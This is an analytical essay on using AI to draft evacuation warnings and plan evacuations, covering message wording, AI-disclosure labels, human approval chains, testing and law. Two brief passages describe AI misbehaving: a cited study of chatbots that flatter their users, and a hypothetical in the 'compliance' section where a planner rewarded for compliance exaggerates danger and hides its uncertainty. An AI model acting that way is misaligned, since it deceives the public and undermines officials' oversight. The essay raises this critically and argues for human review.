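*Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, gives a simulated example of the unclear warnings officials often send. In it, people near a leaking train must begin "SIP protocols" because an "ERZ" is in effect. SIP stands for "shelter in place", but few people know the abbreviation.

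Better wording changes how people respond. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) tested messages built from the Warning Lexicon, a standard set of phrases. People who read these messages understood them better, believed them more and felt more able to act on them than people who read alerts in the usual style, including complete ones. The study did not involve AI, so it supports AI drafts only if a model can reliably fill in such a format, and a simple template would do the same job for most hazards.

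A language model should have an advantage in situations that no template covers, and early tests are encouraging. *CrisiText* (2025) trained models to write warning messages. Written guidelines were essential to good results for unfamiliar types of crisis, while access to earlier messages mattered more for familiar types. *CrisiText* also trained an automatic editor on badly written warnings, and it showed promise at improving them. A county could use an editor like this while an official still wrote the warnings.

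In a pilot for St. Mary's County, Maryland, consultants instructed a model to stay within the character limits and to question requests that named a hazard that is uncommon in the area (Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI with emergency alerts and warnings*). The second instruction could catch a mistaken request, but it could also delay a warning about a rare disaster.

Readers may also react differently to AI-written and human-written messages. In February 2025, University of Texas researchers ran both kinds of emergency preparedness ads on Facebook. The AI ads caused more concern, and the human ones made people feel safer, according to the university's Texas Connect. Concern is probably more useful than reassurance for people who must leave immediately, but it could also lead more people to leave zones that weren't ordered to evacuate, adding traffic. The researchers measured clicks, comments and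 likes, which are weak evidence of whether people would evacuate.

AI writes faster than people, but it's less clear how much time that saves, because somebody still has to check the draft. In the Eaton Fire, 25 minutes passed between the instruction to alert West Altadena and the alert itself. The public accounts don't show how much of that time was spent on wording.

### What disclosure does

Cool Your Bytes' *The Great Trust Deficit* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 76 percent of Americans consider it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person made a picture, video or text. China and the European Union require labels on some AI-generated content, so officials there may have to label an AI-generated evacuation order. The tests below used news, political messages and social media posts, not evacuation orders.

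Simply naming AI as a message's author seems to have little effect on whether people accept it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested policy messages on more than 1,500 Americans, with the messages attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human expert, or left unlabeled. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, the messages moved participants' views by almost 10 points, and the labels made no difference even though most people believed them. In a 2,610-person study of chatbots that flatter their users, a plain notice that the system was an AI didn't measurably change how people rated it (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026)). Notices that described the flattery lowered trust, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations.

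The sender's reputation may still suffer. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. The findings are compatible if people accept the message but think less of whoever sent it. For a county, the loss of trust might then show up at the next hurricane rather than the current one, though nobody has tested that.

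In a study of text-only science posts on a Chinese platform, AI labels lowered trust in true posts and raised it in false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. If people responded to labels on evacuation orders the same way, a bare "written by AI" would be worse than no label.

Limited evidence supports naming the official who approved the order. Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* describes a study of crisis communicators and the public in the United States and Britain. Trust rose when messages made AI's role clear, especially when they highlighted human oversight. The article gives no sample size or effect size, and the study measured trust, not evacuation. But an alert needs a source anyway, so naming the sheriff takes up no extra room. The sheriff should check the plan before being named. If officials routinely sign orders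 they haven't read, their signatures will make people trust bad orders as much as good ones.

Explaining more can help or hurt, depending on what the explanation covers. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared how 40 readers responded to news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, but both disclosures made readers more likely to check the sources. The sample was small, and the participants were reading news at leisure, not deciding whether to evacuate.

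The reason given for using AI can matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study by Li and Lu in which news organizations got a better response when they said they had used AI images to protect privacy than when they said they had used them to save money. By analogy, people might respond better to an evacuation order that says "we used AI to send this in your language" than to one that says only that AI was used.

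In the experiments discussed earlier, people were more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that included a probability, but those warnings didn't come from an AI planner. A phone alert has room for a short description of the danger, such as "the fire has crossed Mill Road," but details about the model and its uncertainty belong on a linked page, where they don't take space from the route.

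Another remedy is to give people some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. A planner could offer residents two safe routes or a choice of shelters. Whether that would raise compliance with an evacuation order is conjecture, and each choice takes time and makes traffic harder to predict.

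### Why compliance is the wrong target

A planner rewarded for compliance would have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, hide its uncertainty and leave out anything that might make people hesitate. These tactics could raise the share of people who leave in a single storm, but they would also raise the share who follow a wrong order.

A bad order sends people down a flooding road or tells people to leave when it was never meant for them. The mistaken January 2025 warning in Los Angeles County could have done the latter if it had been an order. A false alarm isn't necessarily a bad order, since evacuating may have been the right decision given the forecast. Suppose a planner issues 100 orders. Ninety-five are sound, and each would save 10 lives if everyone followed it. The other five send people into danger, and each would kill 40 people if everyone followed it. The table compares three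 ways the public might respond.

| Public response | Follow sound orders | Follow bad orders | Lives saved | Deaths caused | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High compliance | 90% | 90% | 855 | 180 | 675 |
| General distrust | 60% | 60% | 570 | 120 | 450 |
| Well-placed trust | 85% | 20% | 808 | 40 | 768 |

Well-placed trust, in which people follow good orders and question bad ones, saves the most lives. But it produces only 82 percent compliance overall, so a planner scored on compliance would prefer a public that obeys every order.

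Whether checking orders saves more lives than high compliance depends on how many orders are bad and how often people who check still follow sound ones. If fewer than about 1 order in 57 were bad, high compliance would save more lives, because people who question orders sometimes reject sound ones or leave too late. If checking cut compliance with sound orders to 75 percent instead of 85, it would do slightly worse than high compliance even with five bad orders in a hundred. In a fast fire, where checking uses up minutes that people need for driving, officials could reasonably want people to leave before checking.

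People can question only the parts of an evacuation order that they can check. Residents know which road floods, whether the school named as a shelter closed last year, and whether they live in the town an alert names. They can't judge a forecast of a storm surge or a sting jet, a narrow band of very strong wind. Planners should therefore state the place, route, time and reason in the message so that residents can catch errors, and have experts check the forecast before the message is sent.

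Residents who spot an error need somewhere to report it, so that each driver doesn't have to discover it separately. A county could staff a phone line or let people reply to the alert, and the planner could flag an order for an official as soon as several people on the same street reported the road closed.

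## Who should decide, and how should the planner be tested and held to account?

A resident who reports a closed road needs somebody with the power to change the evacuation order. After the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles County, a McChrystal Group review found that county policies on who could issue evacuation warnings and orders had been outdated, unclear and contradictory, according to a summary by Los Angeles County (2025). Designers installing an AI planner under those policies would not have known whose approval it needed.

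### What approval cost in Los Angeles

Each evacuation order in the Palisades Fire went through several people, according to the Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources, report says* (2025). The fire and sheriff's departments chose the areas to evacuate and told an emergency management employee at the command post. That employee called or texted a colleague at the emergency operations center, who updated the Genasys software and sent the alert. The process took 20 to 30 minutes, compared with 30 to 60 under the previous system. The county had signed the expanded Genasys contract only the November before the fire, and four employees had trained on the software.

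Choosing the areas was the only step that required a judgment about who was in danger, and the other steps relayed that decision. In the Eaton Fire, commanders requested alerts about 42 minutes after a crew reported the fire moving west, and the alerts went out 25 minutes later.

The county can cut most of those 25 minutes and still have a person approve every order. *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*, the progress report by the county's chief executive (Nicchitta, 2026), includes the review's recommendation to let the employee at the command post update the zones in Genasys directly. An AI planner could shorten the 42 minutes by having a list of zones, routes and draft messages ready when the crew's report came in.

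Approval of the planner's orders is worth keeping when it prevents more deaths than its delay causes. Suppose a share b of the orders are dangerously wrong, the approver catches a share k of those, and each would otherwise cause B deaths. Approval then prevents an average of b × k × B deaths per order. If it takes m minutes and each minute of delay causes d expected deaths, approval is worth keeping when b × k × B > m × d.

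Suppose a wrong order kills 10 people and the approver catches half of all wrong orders. The table shows how often the planner would have to be wrong for approval to be worthwhile.

| Hazard | Deaths per minute of delay | Approval takes 25 minutes | Approval takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane two days away | 0.0004 | 0.2% of orders | 0.04% |
| Wildfire hours away | 0.02 | 10% | 2% |
| Wildfire minutes away | 0.2 | 100% | 20% |

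A slow approval chain makes automation look better than it is. For a wildfire hours away, letting a planner that was wrong 1 time in 12 issue orders without approval would save lives in a county that needs 25 minutes to approve an order, but lose lives in one that needs 5. Officials should therefore speed up approval before they consider removing the human approver. The approver must also be able to spot wrong orders, because every percentage in the table rises fivefold if they catch only 1 in 10.

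### Four ways to divide the decision

| Arrangement | Delay once a plan is ready | Likely error | Who answers for it | Hazards it could suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises and an official orders | 5 to 30 minutes | The official waits too long or approves without checking | The official who signs | Hurricanes, river floods |
| Officials approve thresholds in advance and the AI acts within them | About a minute | Bad data trigger the rule, or the danger takes a form the rule omits | The officials who adopted the rule | Wildfires with trigger lines, dam failures |
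| AI acts unless an official vetoes | The veto period, perhaps 3 minutes | Nobody is watching, and silence counts as approval | Unclear: the duty officer or the agency | Warnings in fast fires |
| AI acts alone | Seconds | A large mistake goes out before anyone sees it | The agency, but no particular person | Threats that leave seconds and have one safe response |

The delays are rough estimates, apart from the upper end of the range in the first row, which comes from Los Angeles.

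An official who orders each evacuation can become a bottleneck. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) counts 158 evacuation notifications for the Eaton Fire, 100 of them orders. Checking all 158 one by one, at five minutes each, would have taken 13 hours. Commanders have to approve zones in batches, so the planner should show them the few zones where its recommendation is least certain.

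Los Angeles County already has a small example of a rule approved in advance. The fire department now places neighboring zones under a warning whenever it orders a zone to evacuate. If that rule had applied during the Eaton Fire, the zones just west of Lake Avenue would have received a warning hours before the order, though zones farther west might not have. The rule needs no AI, and anyone can check whether commanders followed it. A planner could apply more complicated rules, such as a trigger line that moves with the wind, but officials would find it harder to foresee what those rules would do when they approved them.

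A veto works only if someone is at the screen. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so four trained people working 40 hours each could not have done it, even without illness or vacations. The veto also has to come before the message goes out. The mistaken Kenneth Fire alert reached phones before staff could cancel it, and a veto period would have helped only if their screen had shown that the target area was missing.

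A planner that acts alone seems unsuited to any evacuation, except perhaps one where people below a failing dam have a single marked path uphill.

A county can use different arrangements for different messages. It could let the planner send warnings unless an official objects and issue wildfire orders under rules approved in advance, but leave hurricane orders to officials, who have hours to consider them. Whatever the arrangement, firefighters and deputies should keep the power to start an evacuation on their own judgment, as they have in Los Angeles. The review recommended training them to report any evacuation they start, and a planner would need those reports too, or it might send other zones onto the same road.

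### Who should set the objective

Somebody has to decide how much money or disruption is justified to save a life, and whether to limit the risk to any one group. If officials don't decide this, the company that writes the software will, probably through default settings that nobody outside the company reads. Elected officials should make these choices because voters can remove them from office. They should publish their decisions before the hurricane or fire season, when nobody knows which neighborhoods will be threatened.

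A rehearsal can show officials the effects of a weight, which few could judge from the number alone. Suppose a coastal county faces 40 storms over several decades. Twenty have a 3 percent chance of striking, twelve a 10 percent chance and eight a 40 percent chance. As in the earlier hurricane example, an order causes one death in transit, costs $30 million and cuts the deaths in a strike from 50 to 5.

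| Published weight on money | Orders | False alarms | Expected deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 35 | 65 | $1.2 billion |
| $10 million counts as one death | 20 | about 16 | 72 | $600 million |
| $3.3 million counts as one death | 8 | about 5 | 114 | $240 million |

Moving from the third row to the second costs about $9 million per death avoided. Moving from the second to the first costs about $86 million and more than doubles the number of false alarms. A county board can argue about those figures in public much more easily than it could argue about a coefficient.

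Politicians may not want to publish the value they place on a life, and some will prefer to leave the weights vague so they can blame the software. A state could require counties to publish their weights before using a planner. Officials should be able to depart from the weights in an emergency if they record the reason at the time.

Making one elected person responsible helps. Los Angeles County voters approved a measure that will put an elected county executive in charge of emergency management from December 2028. Until then, responsibility is spread across departments. In August 2026, 19 months after the fires, department heads were still reviewing the final draft of the county's new evacuation procedures, according to Nicchitta.

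### What made one simulation useful to officials

Rehearsals are of little use if officials don't believe them. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) describe 16 months of work with a university's emergency preparedness team. They simulated people whose decisions and messages came from a language model, GPT-4.1, and whose walking followed ordinary rules.

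Their first attempt simulated 100 students reacting to a lockdown announcement and spreading rumors online. It failed because the officials could not check the results. They thought rumors were a serious problem, but they had no records of how real ones had spread, often through private channels.

The researchers then switched to the university's graduation ceremony, which is held every year in a stadium where anyone can watch the crowd leave. The officials reviewed a simulation with 500 students and listed what was missing, including aisles, volunteers, people with limited mobility and the wording of the real announcement. In a version with 3,000 students, crowds collided on interior routes well before they reached the exits. The officials used recordings of this larger simulation to train volunteers.

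In May 2025 the researchers watched the real ceremony and found a large error in the simulation, which had contained only students acting alone. More than half of the people at the ceremony were family or friends, and the worst crowding came from students trying to reach them. After the researchers added families and increased the simulated crowd to about 13,000, three of the officials judged that it matched what they normally saw.

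The team waited until then to use the simulation for emergencies. Moving the volunteers made little difference to evacuation speed, though the officials had expected it to help. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time to get 80 percent of the crowd out by 23 percent. The university adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different emergencies, and began reviewing whether opening the exit was feasible.

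This is good evidence about what wins officials' trust, but weaker evidence that the simulation was accurate. The researchers checked it against a calm crowd on a normal day, and people may behave differently in a bomb threat. The study also covers only one university and five main participants. A county repeating the study could start by comparing simulated departures with real ones in traffic after a stadium event, or in a drill like the one in Topanga in April 2026.

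### Testing before an emergency

Designers can test the planner by replaying past disasters, giving it each forecast and report only at the time officials received it. If the planner is built on a language model, its training data may include the outcomes of famous disasters, so the replays should use events that happened after its training, or older ones with the places and outcomes changed. The replays should also include storms that missed, because a planner tested only on disasters would score best by always ordering everyone out.

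Replays are also limited because nobody knows how residents would have responded to an order that officials never gave. Designers have to model household behavior instead, and they should run each replay with several versions of the model.

Testers also need to run the planner on scenarios that haven't happened. Six fires started in Los Angeles County between January 7 and 9, 2025, and the sheriff's department had already sent deputies and cars to the Palisades Fire when the Eaton Fire began. Testers could simulate a second fire starting halfway through a run and check whether the planner assigns the same buses to both.

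Testers should then introduce faults. They can freeze the fire map while its timestamp keeps advancing, delete a zone's boundary, send contradictory reports from two crews, or switch off the cell towers that carry the alerts. A good planner would detect the fault, alert an official and widen its estimate of the danger. The tests should also cover the duty officer. If trainers put a wrong recommendation into some drills without telling the officer, they can measure how many the officer catches, which is k in the formula above. Los Angeles County's duty officers already practice sending alerts every month, so adding such errors would take little extra time.

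To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of a planner's orders are dangerously wrong, testers need about 150 independent cases without any such order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study covered only 50 real evacuations in detail, so most of the test cases will have to be simulated, and the reliability of the result will depend on how accurate the simulator is.

### Judging an order after the event

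The outcome of a single evacuation is weak evidence of whether the order was right, because most justified hurricane orders turn out to be false alarms. If the hazard strikes after almost everyone has left, few people die, and critics can ask why so many had to leave. An official who orders no evacuation when the hazard has a 40 percent chance of striking will look sensible more often than not.

It is fairer to score a decision on what was known at the time. Under the cost-loss rule, an order was right if the estimated probability of the storm arriving was above the threshold, whether or not it then arrived. Reviewers would have to check separately that the planner's probabilities were calibrated, because otherwise the planner could justify any order by exaggerating the danger.

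Judging people only on what they knew can be too generous, because it excuses them for not finding out more. Citygate cleared the Eaton Fire commanders partly because they had no aerial view. It also recommended finding other sources of information for times when aircraft can't fly, and the Los Angeles County Fire Department supports assigning a specialist to gather that information. Reviewers of a planner should likewise ask which data its designers could have supplied but didn't.

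The reviewers' independence matters too. The fire department commissioned the Citygate report on its own decisions. County agencies could comment on a draft of the McChrystal Group review, and outsiders can't tell what changed because the county's lawyers refused to release the drafts (MyNewsLA). The lawyers called letting agencies comment standard practice, and it can correct factual mistakes. But the McChrystal review also had no mandate to assign blame, according to Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*. Art Botterell, a specialist in emergency alerts, told Toohey and Jarvie that nobody raises a hand if you ask of such reports, "Whose responsibility was this?"

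The planner should record every approval and veto for reviewers, with the time of each. After the Los Angeles fires, one recommendation was that staff save screenshots of call logs before midnight each day. An automatic record would be more complete, but it would help hold people to account only if a body outside the county and the software company can read it.

### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Its *Annex III* lists high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic management and systems that dispatch emergency first responders or set priorities among them. The annex doesn't mention evacuation orders.

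The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) includes examples that the Commission describes as not exhaustive. The examples relevant to a planner are in two of its lists, *Essential Services* and *Critical Infrastructure*.

| What the system does | Status in the draft examples |
|---|---|
| Forecasts how a wildfire may spread | Not high-risk |
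| Recommends where to send crews during a wildfire | High-risk, even though staff decide |
| Suggests where to place crews before a likely emergency, for a commander to confirm | Exempt |
| Analyzes traffic without changing it | Not high-risk |
| Adjusts traffic lights | High-risk |
| Chooses which zones evacuate | Not addressed |

A planner that also sent ambulances or changed traffic lights would be high-risk. One that only chose zones and drafted alerts might not be, although its choices could endanger far more people than a badly timed traffic light. Regulators could plausibly argue that the rule on dispatching covers this planner too, because ordering a zone to evacuate also determines where deputies go to knock on doors, but that argument is untested. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points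 out. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2, 2027.

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services is high-impact. A federal agency would almost certainly have to test an evacuation planner before using it, assess its effects and keep people in oversight of it. But the memorandum doesn't bind states or counties, which issue nearly all American evacuation orders.

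Liability is less settled. California's Emergency Services Act generally protects state and local governments from claims over discretionary decisions in an emergency, and many other states have similar protections. Deciding whether to evacuate a zone is clearly discretionary. A rule approved in advance could weaken that protection. If the rule required an order and none went out, a victim's lawyer could argue that officials had no discretion. Counties may therefore have a legal reason to keep their policies vague, even where a firm rule would save lives. Legislators could remove that reason by protecting governments that adopt and follow a published rule.

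A software company doesn't automatically share a government's immunity. In the EU, a revised product liability directive covers software sold from December 9, 2026, so people injured by a defective planner could claim against its maker without proving negligence. They would still have to show that the planner was defective, not just that the evacuation went badly, which would require the planner's records. A public agency should keep its own copy so that claimants don't have to rely on the company they are suing for evidence.
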